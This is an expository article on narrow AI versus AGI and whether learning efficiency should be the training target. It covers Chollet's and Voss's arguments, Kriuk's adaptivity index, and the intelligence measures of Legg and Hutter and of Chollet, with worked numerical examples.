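# Artificial general intelligence and narrow AI: should intelligence itself be the training target?

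## Narrow AI, general AI and objective functions

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is AI that is competent only at a task, or a set of tasks, that its developers chose in advance. A chess program is narrow however well it plays, and so is a program that only reads X-rays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's. Researchers disagree about what that breadth consists of and whether any existing system has it. Some count the tasks a system can already do, while others look at how well it handles tasks it wasn't prepared for.

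Developers build most modern AI by optimisation. They choose a number that measures success, called an objective function, and a procedure adjusts the system step by step to improve that number. For a narrow system, the task suggests the objective function, such as the number of games won in chess. No single task does this for a general system, and some researchers have concluded that AGI needs a different sort of target, a measure of how little data and time a system needs to acquire and use knowledge. Whether they are right depends a good deal on whether "target" means the goal of the researchers, of the training procedure, or of the finished machine.

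### Where the terms come from

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought was too controversial. In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls emailing friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but liked the alternatives less.

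In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) use the term AGI to mark a break with task-by-task work. They describe most of the field as narrow AI, which produces programs for tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem-proving, some of them extremely successful. In their view, this work assumes that solving such subproblems in isolation brings real AI much closer. They see some truth in the assumption but think researchers overrate it, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. They loosely define AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomy that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created.

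Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" before Legg did, in a 1997 paper about future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud described systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. This overlaps with what Goertzel and Pennachin wrote, but Gubrud emphasized whether the machine could take over the work, from running a mine to planning a battle, while Goertzel and Pennachin made learning to solve unfamiliar problems part of the definition. People still disagree about AGI in much the same way, and several AI laboratories now define it by the work it can do.

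Goertzel concedes that no real system will be totally general, because each will handle some kinds of problems better than others. Generality comes in degrees, and anyone who claims that one system is more general than another has to specify over which tasks.

The older terms "weak" and "strong" AI cause confusion here because the philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for a different purpose, to name two claims about computers and minds. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in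 a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man's answers look like a native speaker's even though he doesn't understand any of them.

That argument doesn't depend on how many tasks the program can do. If Searle is right, a machine could take over every job in the economy and still understand nothing. Later writers nonetheless used his terms to describe breadth, which is all that "narrow" and "general" refer to. "Weak AI" became a common synonym for narrow AI, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel means by AGI. Goertzel avoided this usage partly because Searle had meant something different by the terms, and partly because "weak" is an odd label for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

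### Two definitions of artificial intelligence

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI in 1968 as the attempt to build machines that can carry out "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". By this standard a chess program is AI because a person needs intelligence to play chess, however the program arrives at its moves. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts this with a definition of AI as getting machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A program written for chess fails that standard because its programmers prepared it for the game. To meet it, a machine would have to play an unfamiliar game reasonably well soon after someone gave it the rules.

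Writers credit the second definition to John McCarthy, another founder, but the attribution is loose. Chollet presents the wording as a paraphrase of McCarthy by José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish researcher on AI evaluation. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) quotes McCarthy directly as defining AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", with no reference to unseen tasks. Lecture slides from AEPIA (2014), the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence, date this quotation to 2007. McCarthy did want generality, but according to Chollet he expected it to come from better knowledge bases (larger and better-organised stores of explicit facts) rather than from learning.

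Minsky's views do not fit neatly on his side of the contrast either. In 1955 he, McCarthy and two colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave the field its name. Their proposal, which appears in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Rapaport, 2022), rests on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and every other feature of intelligence. Much later, in an interview that Goertzel and Pennachin chose as their epigraph, Minsky complained that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". It is therefore safer to treat the two definitions as standards for the field than as the two men's personal views. Rapaport also lists a 2019 definition by Pei Wang that is related to the unseen-task standard. It defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

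Hernández-Orallo thinks that most AI research has in practice followed Minsky, and that machines now do the tasks without being intelligent. He calls this an anomaly but also one reason for the field's success, since a system designed for a single function often performs it more predictably than a person would. He credits Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to the research team, helped by a powerful computer. He regards narrow and general systems as equally legitimate, but wants researchers to evaluate specialised systems by their performance on their task and general ones by their abilities, including what they can learn to do. Researchers still draw this distinction. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, warns that isolated successes on tasks can hide how a system copes with variation and change.

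### Loss and reward

Programmers can write a chess system by hand. They decide that a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five, add rules about king safety, and have the program search many moves ahead for the line of play with the highest total. Deep Blue broadly worked this way. Another kind of system, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, starts with the rules of chess and a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and improves by playing against itself.

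The learner's training procedure needs some signal for which way to move the parameters. One possibility is a loss, a measure of error that training lowers. Suppose the learner estimates its chance of winning from a position as

$$v = 0.5 + w \times d$$

where $d$ is its lead in pawns and $w$ is a parameter, currently 0.1. One pawn ahead, it puts its chance at 0.6. It then wins the game, so the best estimate in hindsight would have been 1. If the loss is the squared error, its value is

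$$L = (1 - v)^2 = (1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$$

The procedure next calculates how a small change in $w$ would affect the loss. Here the slope is $-2 \times (1 - 0.6) \times 1 = -0.8$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. The procedure raises $w$ a little, say by $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$, to 0.14. The new estimate is 0.64, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

If the learner had lost the game, the same calculation would have lowered $w$. Over many games, the increases and decreases balance when the estimate matches the true frequency of wins. If a player one pawn up wins seven games in ten (ignoring draws), the average loss is lowest at an estimate of 0.7, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.22 at an estimate of 0.6. It never reaches zero because the same estimate applies to both the games that are won and the games that are lost. Training a large neural network repeats this kind of adjustment across billions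 of parameters instead of one.

A reward is a score for results, and training raises its average. An obvious choice for chess is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A learner that wins five games out of ten, draws three and loses two earns an average reward of 0.3. The squared error above compares an estimate with a known answer, but this reward scores a whole game without identifying which moves deserve credit. The learner therefore has to play many games, and training makes the moves that tended to precede wins more probable. Rewards and errors are mathematically similar, because putting a minus sign in front of a reward gives a quantity to minimize.

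Neither number, taken at the end of training, measures how quickly the learner improved. One learner may reach an average reward of 0.3 after ten thousand games and another after ten million, yet their final scores are identical. Anyone who thinks intelligence consists of learning quickly will find these objectives unsatisfying.

### Three meanings of "training target"

A research target is whatever developers try to improve and measure, whether or not any model trains on it. The common case, as Hernández-Orallo describes it, is average performance, a weighted sum of the system's results. For a set of $n$ tasks it comes to

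$$A = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + \dots + p_n r_n$$

where $r_1$ is the result to expect from the system on the first task, $p_1$ is the weight of that task, and the weights add up to 1. With chess as the only task, the hand-written program may get full marks. Suppose a team adds Go and draughts with equal weights, and the program scores 1 at chess and 0 at the games it cannot play. Its average drops to one third. On the worst-case version of the measure, which takes the lowest result on any task in the set, it scores 0.

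Researchers can also measure something other than final results, such as how many games a learner needs to reach a given strength. A team with that target would prefer a learner that needs ten thousand games to one that needs ten million, even though both were trained only to win. Chollet has this kind of target in mind when he writes that a good definition of intelligence should serve as an objective function. He wants it to guide research, where scientists do the optimising by choosing which ideas to pursue.

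The training objective is the loss or reward used to adjust a model's parameters. The hand-written chess program has none, because its programmers make the adjustments. The learner's training objective is winning. To make learning efficiency the objective instead, developers could, for example, give the system a series of unfamiliar board games and reward its average result over twenty rounds of each. A system that needed thousands of rounds to play well would receive very little reward, so training would favour parameters that let it learn new games quickly.

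The aim of the finished system is the outcome that its choices work towards across different situations. In the hand-written program, anyone can read the aim in the code, which tells the search to pick the sequence of moves with the highest total. The learner has no such code. After training, its parameters turn positions into moves, and nobody has to compute the reward any more. More than one aim can fit the same training history. If the side that captured more material also won every training game, parameters that steer towards winning and parameters that steer towards captures could have earned the same reward. The difference would show only in a position where winning requires giving up the queen.

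The same uncertainty applies to a system trained to learn quickly. It might seek out new things to learn, or it might learn chess quickly when asked and have no aim beyond winning the current game.

### The question in its exact forms

Researchers could measure learning efficiency and count gains in it as progress towards AGI. Developers could train models on it, using a loss or reward that depends on how fast the model masters new tasks. A finished system could also pursue it as a goal, acting to become a better learner. A person can consistently support only the first of these, or support training for fast learning while wanting a system whose aims come entirely from its users.

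Chollet argues that work towards AGI should aim at the ability to learn instead of skill at chosen tasks, as does Peter Voss in his chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Other researchers expect general intelligence to follow from ordinary objectives, such as predicting text or earning reward, if the model and its environment are rich enough. Others define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the skill. Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that anyone could aim at. These positions do not all answer the same question. The expectation that ordinary objectives will produce general intelligence is a view about training, and someone who holds it may still want researchers to measure how efficiently the resulting systems learn.

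## The case for aiming at intelligence instead of tasks

François Chollet, who worked at Google when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur, do not set out their case for aiming at learning in numbered steps, but their writings together support this version of it:

1. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by building in what they know about the task or by supplying enough training data.
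2. Intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, so skill at a fixed task does not show that a system is intelligent.
3. Researchers improve what they measure, usually by the cheapest means available.
4. If they measure skill at fixed tasks, they will therefore produce systems that are good at those tasks and at little else.
5. Researchers who want AGI should therefore aim at learning efficiency, meaning how little experience and time a system needs to reach a given skill on a new task.

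### How developers buy skill

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill. One way is to give a system priors, which are anything useful for a task that the system has before it starts. Deep Blue's rules for valuing chess positions were priors. So was the method inside ANALOGY, a program that the researcher Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve a kind of geometric puzzle found in IQ tests. Evans worked out how to solve the puzzles and coded his solution. Chollet argues that in cases like this, the developer has passed the test rather than the machine.

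Developers can also make a program more skilled at a task by giving it more training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations along with the right action for each. In a new situation, the program copies the action from the most similar entry. Suppose that only two things matter in a driving game, the car's speed and its position on the road, and that each can take 100 values. A table with 10,000 entries then covers the whole game. The program does learn, in the sense that it plays better as the table fills up. But more entries don't improve its rule for finding similar situations, so it is no better prepared for a second game than it was at the start, and its developers have to fill another table.

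A given amount of data covers less of a task as the number of relevant quantities grows. With ten quantities instead of two, a complete table would need $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ entries. Chollet claims only that such a system can solve tasks for which developers can generate unlimited data, such as video games. He thinks generating that much data is impractical for driving on real roads, and cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a deep learning model to learn to drive.

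That limit complicates the argument. If a system does well at a task whose possibilities nobody could have covered in advance, it must be generalising to some extent, so its skill is evidence of something besides its developers' spending. Chollet allows for this but thinks the score alone cannot show how much the system generalised. Researchers must also consider the system's priors, its experience, and how far the test differs from anything the system or its developers have seen.

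### The process and its product

When a person plays chess well, it is reasonable to conclude that the person is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it, using an ability that would have worked for many other skills too. The same conclusion does not follow for a strong chess program, which may have acquired its skill in another way. Chollet thinks that people who credit the program with intelligence are confusing a process with its product. The process was the engineers' thinking, which they could have applied to a vast range of other problems. The program is the product, and he considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

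In Chollet's view, general abilities are sufficient but not necessary for mastering chess. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of computer science and psychology, listed the abilities that chess involves in humans, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need those abilities to win. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without them in 1997, and its builders had learned how to make a chess program but very little about human thought.

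Chollet uses the same distinction to defend critics long accused of moving the goalposts on AI. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet argues that if intelligence consists in acquiring skills, the only task that can demonstrate it is acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. Playing chess well would not qualify, but learning many unfamiliar games from scratch might.

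In *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, Torres Montoya (2018) compares two systems. One identifies which environment it is in and looks up the best solution, which its designers have stored. The other has no stored solutions, so it generates candidates, compares how well they work, and keeps the better ones. The first performs better, but Torres Montoya considers only the second intelligent. He contrasts this view with a popular definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Anyone who accepts that definition has to call the first system more intelligent, provided that its store covers enough environments, so the example won't persuade them.

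### External and internal intelligence

Voss (2002) drew a similar distinction 17 years before Chollet in *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay written for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. He held that a system is generally intelligent because it can acquire, improve and apply knowledge and skills, not because of how much it knows or how many skills it has. He also pointed out that developers help their systems even when they write no rules for them. Someone who selects and formats the data before a program receives it has already decided what is relevant, and Voss wrote that this additional intelligence "resides in the human, not the software".

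Voss proposed to test his own prototype on three simulated jobs. It would watch security monitors for anything abnormal, name objects for a user who steered its "eye" by voice, and explore a maze full of helpful and harmful objects. He conceded that existing programs had done all of these many times. His experiment would instead test whether one system could learn all three without task-specific programming or adjustment, which the scores alone would not show.

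Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, turn this into a contrast between external intelligence, which belongs to the programmer or data scientist, and internal intelligence, which belongs to the system. They compare the two in a short table, which comes to this:

| | External, fixed | Internal, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Having knowledge and skills, or coding them in | Acquiring knowledge and skills by learning |
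| Abilities | Specific to a domain and fairly fixed, whether they rest on rules or statistics | General, sensitive to context, and growing through continued learning |
| Improvement | Someone outside the system starts it | The system improves on its own, from experience |

A system that learned from a huge dataset can still fall in the left-hand column, because Voss and Jovanović care about whether it keeps learning once people are using it. Their contrast also covers autonomy, which is separate from learning efficiency. A system might learn very quickly from a teacher who chooses every lesson, or very slowly with no teacher at all. Voss wants both efficiency and autonomy, while the numbered argument above supports only efficiency.

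### The narrow AI trap

Voss and Jovanović argue that incentives lead researchers to build what they already measure. Academics need publications, and companies need impressive demonstrations, or a victory over humans at some game, to raise funding. Most researchers try to beat existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and few try to change them. An early version of AGI would do badly on those benchmarks and on professional entrance exams, so a team that built one would have few impressive results to show.

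They think that even a team with a good theory, enough money and the right benchmarks risks falling into what they call the "narrow AI trap". People want to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time, and the quickest way to get a result is often for the developers to work out the solution themselves and build it in, rather than build a system able to find it. Each such decision improves the demonstration but not the system's own ability to learn. Voss's company appears to have taken a detour of this kind. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss sums up its path as "From AGI to Narrow Commercial, back to AGI".

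Chollet found the same pattern in the large game-playing projects of the 2010s. OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and described the project as a step towards AI that can handle the complexity of the real world. Five beat top human players, but it played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet also notes that winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, are often too specialised to use on the real version of the problem.

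In his view, adding more tasks doesn't remove the problem if developers know the tasks beforehand, because they can still prepare a system for each one. Designers of human intelligence tests avoid this by assuming that people do not practise for them, but that is hard to enforce when the test-taker is a program whose developers have read the questions.

A similar worry surfaced in late 2025 about much more capable systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he was confused that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged so far behind. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay by Patel, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, nobody needs to train these skills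 in beforehand. Such training looks like a modern way of buying skill. The gap that puzzled Sutskever is weaker evidence, because a model's economic impact also depends on how fast businesses change the way they work.

Voss and Jovanović called it "extremely unlikely" that systems like GPT, which learn to generate text by training on enormous amounts of it, would grow into AGI with relatively minor enhancements. They argued that such systems acquire almost all their knowledge before anyone uses them and can't update it in real time, and that relying on correlations leaves them without robust reasoning. They added that neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

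This forecast predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so it describes the weaknesses of an earlier generation and is not evidence about what later models can do. Voss also has a commercial interest, because he runs Aigo.ai, which sells what he calls a "chatbot with a brain" to companies such as 1-800-Flowers. The chatbot uses "cognitive AI", an approach that builds memory, reasoning and continuous learning into one design, and the paper recommends this approach as the most direct path to AGI. The event notice for FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a talk Voss gave that February, shows him still promoting it over large language models. But he told the podcast InTechnology that he would change his mind about the path to AGI if somebody found a way to train a model in bulk and then update the model itself in real time.

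### Learning efficiency as the target

Chollet wants to make better use of researchers' habit of improving whatever is measured. Shared tests and competitions sped up progress in image recognition and autonomous driving because every team could see who was ahead. If researchers had an equally clear measure of learning efficiency, he expects that they would improve that too, and would notice promising methods they now pass over because these have no immediate application. His "objective function" is a target for research, not a training loss, although he thinks gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters) and human researchers are both prone to taking shortcuts.

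Chollet's warning that researchers improve what they measure by the easiest means also applies to a test of learning efficiency. Some might guess what sort of puzzles it contains and generate millions of similar ones for practice. He therefore wants the tasks to be unknown to the developers as well as the system, and the measure to account for priors and experience. His formula for doing so and the ARC benchmark he built along these lines each have their own problems.

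In 2002 Voss rejected the idea of evolving general intelligence inside a computer, partly because he thought no known function measured it on a single scale. Without one, an evolutionary process would have nothing to optimise. He chose to design the system by hand instead. So he wanted researchers to aim at general intelligence but denied that an optimisation procedure could do the same.

Neither Chollet nor Voss thinks that every developer should aim at learning. Chollet says that performance on a task is the right measure if people only want the system to handle that task as specified. A company that wants only a chess machine should measure how well it plays chess. A different measure makes sense when a system has to cope with situations its creators did not foresee, as a household robot does, or when people want to reuse it for other work. Voss adds that generality requires more resources.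 He says that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion with the same resources if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. Torres Montoya goes further and says that a system with good stored solutions for every environment it will meet does not need intelligence.

### An "adaptive" stage between narrow and general AI

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes a different measure of progress, the number of decisions people still have to make on a system's behalf. Many of these concern hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training begins. The 0.05 that controlled the size of each adjustment in the previous section's chess example was a hyperparameter. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project has more than fifty such choices. Published results rarely mention the work that went into them.

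He places "artificial adaptive intelligence" between narrow AI and AGI. A system belongs to this stage to the extent that it performs competitively across a diverse range of tasks without any settings that people have to tune. He distinguishes it from automated tuning, in which a search program picks the settings but people still have to configure the search. AGI would go beyond adaptive AI by forming its own goals. To measure progress he suggests an "adaptivity index",

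$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right) \times \rho$$

where $h$ is the average number of settings that people must choose to use the system on a new task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a specialised system tuned by hand, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, and the adaptive one needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$.

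Kriuk reports no experiments and says that no system without such settings exists yet. He also admits that developers could cheat by hiding their choices in fixed constants. The formula also has no term for data, which is a more serious problem for anyone who cares about learning efficiency. Chollet's lookup table needs no new settings when it moves to another game, and with unlimited examples it would play well, so it could score close to 1.

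His account of narrowness is more provocative. He calls a system narrow if a person has to intervene whenever new circumstances require it to behave differently. By that definition, the large general-purpose models of 2026 are mostly narrow, however many things they can do, because people adapt them by writing prompts and retraining them. He does count it in a model's favour when it works out how to do a new task from a few examples. But the definition seems too strict about instructions, since human employees also change what they do when a manager tells them to, and nobody thinks that makes their intelligence narrow.

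### Which premises are empirical

With enough data and computing power, developers can build systems that are skilled at chess and many video games. Whether they can do the same for tasks where data is scarce, or where there are too many possibilities to cover, is an open empirical question, and the answer may differ from task to task.

The claim that skill does not show intelligence depends mainly on how one defines intelligence. It follows if intelligence means the ability to acquire skills, but someone who prefers Minsky's task-based definition can reject it without making a factual mistake. In people, skill and the ability to learn go together, and researchers could still test how well one predicts the other in a given kind of machine.

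The claim that researchers improve what they measure is an empirical claim about people. The evidence is mostly cases that Chollet picked to make his point, such as Deep Blue and OpenAI Five, and neither he nor Voss compares similar research groups that had different targets. The further claim that targeting tasks produces task-bound systems is also empirical, and it is the easiest to challenge. It assumes that specialised solutions still require fewer resources than general ones as the number of tasks grows, and critics reply that training on a narrow objective, such as predicting text, can produce a broad system.

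The recommendation to aim at learning efficiency depends on both a definition of AGI that emphasises unfamiliar tasks and an expectation that researchers will reach AGI sooner by aiming at learning directly. Voss accepted in 2002 that conventional research would eventually converge with work on AGI, but he objected that this would probably take a long time without deliberate guidance.

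## How learning efficiency is defined, and whether it can be general

To aim for learning efficiency, researchers need a way to tell which of two systems learns more efficiently. Chollet proposes a formula for this, which uses the same mathematics as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older measure of how much a system achieves, whether or not it had to learn anything first.

### Reward across many environments

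In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. They picture an agent that chooses actions and an environment that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The environment could be a maze, a coin-guessing game or a chess opponent. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

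where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect there. $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total. Like the average performance described earlier, this is a weighted sum of results. What is new is the choice of weights.

The weights depend on $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. They favour simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest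 hypothesis that fits the data is best. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The environments a machine meets in practice need not have the shortest programs.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with a complexity of 2 and the other with a complexity of 10. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one. A generalist earns 0.5 in both. Their scores are

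$$2^{-2} \times 1 + 2^{-10} \times 0 = 0.25$$

$$2^{-2} \times 0.5 + 2^{-10} \times 0.5 \approx 0.1255$$

The specialist scores about twice as much. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, but its low score would also depend on chess being complex. A specialist in the complex environment above would score only about 0.001. The full measure favours generalists more than this example does, because it includes infinitely many other environments. The weights add up to at most 1, and if they add up to more than 0.5, an agent that earns 0.5 everywhere will beat the first specialist. Even so, most of that agent's score comes from simple environments.

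Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much speed matters. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, getting 0.2 in each, and then gets 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 the second agent leads by 936 to 900. In Legg and Hutter's measure, how much speed matters depends on the environment. Since no environment can give more than 1 in total reward, each has its own reward schedule, and some give most of their reward early while others give most of it late.

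Fast learning therefore raises an agent's score, but knowing the answers in advance raises it just as well. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a program can score almost as well if later rewards count for less and less. The program only needs a lookup table of AIXI's actions for a long enough opening stretch. Legg and Hutter write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, yet their measure doesn't separate the two.

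### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates them by dividing a system's achievement by the information it needed. Written with fewer subscripts, his formula for the intelligence of a system is

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \Big( \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \Big)$$

The formula averages over a set of tasks $T$, called the scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest. $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback the system goes through in training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task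 gets a lower score.

The fraction contains the generalisation difficulty $GD$, the priors $P$ and the experience $E$. All three depend on the system and the task, and difficulty and experience also depend on the curriculum. Chollet defines all of these with Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as $H$. $H(a|b)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when it has $b$ to work from. If $S$ is the shortest program that solves the task at the required level, and $IS_0$ is the system before training, the priors are

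$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S|IS_0)}{H(S)}$$

If the solution is 1,000 bits long and the initial system contains enough relevant information to cut that to 800, the priors are 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to this value.

Experience is a sum over the steps of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S|IS_t) - H(S|IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

Each term is how much the data at step $t$ could shorten the rest of the solution for the system in its state at that step. Noise and anything the system has already absorbed don't count. If a fast learner picks up all it needs in ten steps, another ninety steps of the same material add nothing to its experience, but all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them. Experience in this sense differs from dataset size, and a page of rules may contain more of it than a million frames of video.

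Generalisation difficulty is

$$GD = \frac{H(S|S_{train}, IS_0)}{H(S)}$$

where $S_{train}$ is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. In words, Chollet describes this as the fraction of the solution that the training program and the initial system explain, but the formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. The rest of his discussion fits the formula, since he says that difficulty is zero when the shortest training program also works on the test.

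Chollet illustrates difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet concludes that a program prepared for the unexpected is longer than one fitted only to past data.

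Suppose two systems always reach the required skill on a single task with a difficulty of 0.4, and $\omega_T \times \theta_T = 1$. The first system has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, and the second has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.3.

$$\frac{0.4}{0.5 + 0.7} \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.4}{0.2 + 0.3} = 0.8$$

The two systems would score the same on an ordinary test of skill, but under Chollet's formula the second is more than twice as intelligent. The first system's priors and experience add up to more than 1 because it learns slowly and needed to see some of the information more than once.

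The equal difficulty is an assumption, because difficulty depends partly on what each system knows at the start. Difficulty can't exceed 1 minus the priors, apart from small constants, because what the system already contains doesn't add to it. A system with priors of 0.7 could therefore face a difficulty of at most 0.3. Prior knowledge lowers the score by increasing the denominator and limiting the numerator. A system that can do the task before training scores close to zero, whereas Legg and Hutter would treat it in the opposite way.

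### Data, time and energy

Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. He lists other quantities that researchers could add: the computation needed to learn a skill and to use it afterwards, the delay before the system has a working solution, the energy used, and the risk involved in gathering experience. For example, an animal that learns which snakes are dangerous by trying them all may learn quickly, but evolution will not favour it. Chollet thinks that information efficiency is the most useful target for AI research at present, and that in many settings a system that needs less information will also use less energy and take fewer risks.

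Ranking systems by data can still give a different order from ranking them by time. Suppose one learner masters a task in 10 attempts but computes for two hours after each, while another needs 10,000 attempts and no computation between them. In a simulator that runs ten attempts per second, the second learner finishes in about 17 minutes and the first takes 20 hours. On a physical robot that needs a minute per attempt, the first learner still finishes within a day, while the second takes about a week. The first learner uses less data in both cases, but which one is faster depends on how long an attempt takes compared with the computation.

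Legg and Hutter's measure counts time in rounds of interaction and doesn't limit how much an agent computes between rounds, so AIXI can score highest even though it needs unlimited computation. Anyone who calls a system a "fast" learner needs to specify whether they mean that it learns from few examples, in little time or with little computation.

### What the scores depend on

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A researcher can find a short program that produces a given string, but cannot in general rule out a shorter one. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their measure. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a critique of Chollet's paper, the computer scientist Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true values. Researchers have built working approximations of Legg and Hutter's measure, but these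 come without such a guarantee.

Chollet suggests treating the creation of an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, with a computable approximation of his formula as the objective function. To compare systems, he advises evaluators to choose ones that can learn the same tasks and start with similar priors, set a skill level that all of them can reach, and see which needs the least experience. Evaluators can use the formula to decide what to hold constant without having to calculate it.

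Complexity also depends on the language the programs are written in, or equivalently on the reference machine that runs them. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two, and Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But even a constant of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the two-environment example, a language that swapped the complexities of 2 and 10 would cut the specialist's score from 0.25 to 0.001, while the generalist's would stay at 0.1255.

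Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of reference machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. In one of their examples, the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, an agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Some choices of machine bring AIXI's score close to the minimum. Others can bring any computable agent's score as close as desired to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing.

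The choice of machine matters less for systems that only make predictions. A predictor learns the right answer after each guess, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent that expects disaster if it departs from its routine may never depart from it, and never discover that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter consider their problematic machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for whether a machine is natural. One could require that a machine's programs translate easily into those of a trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

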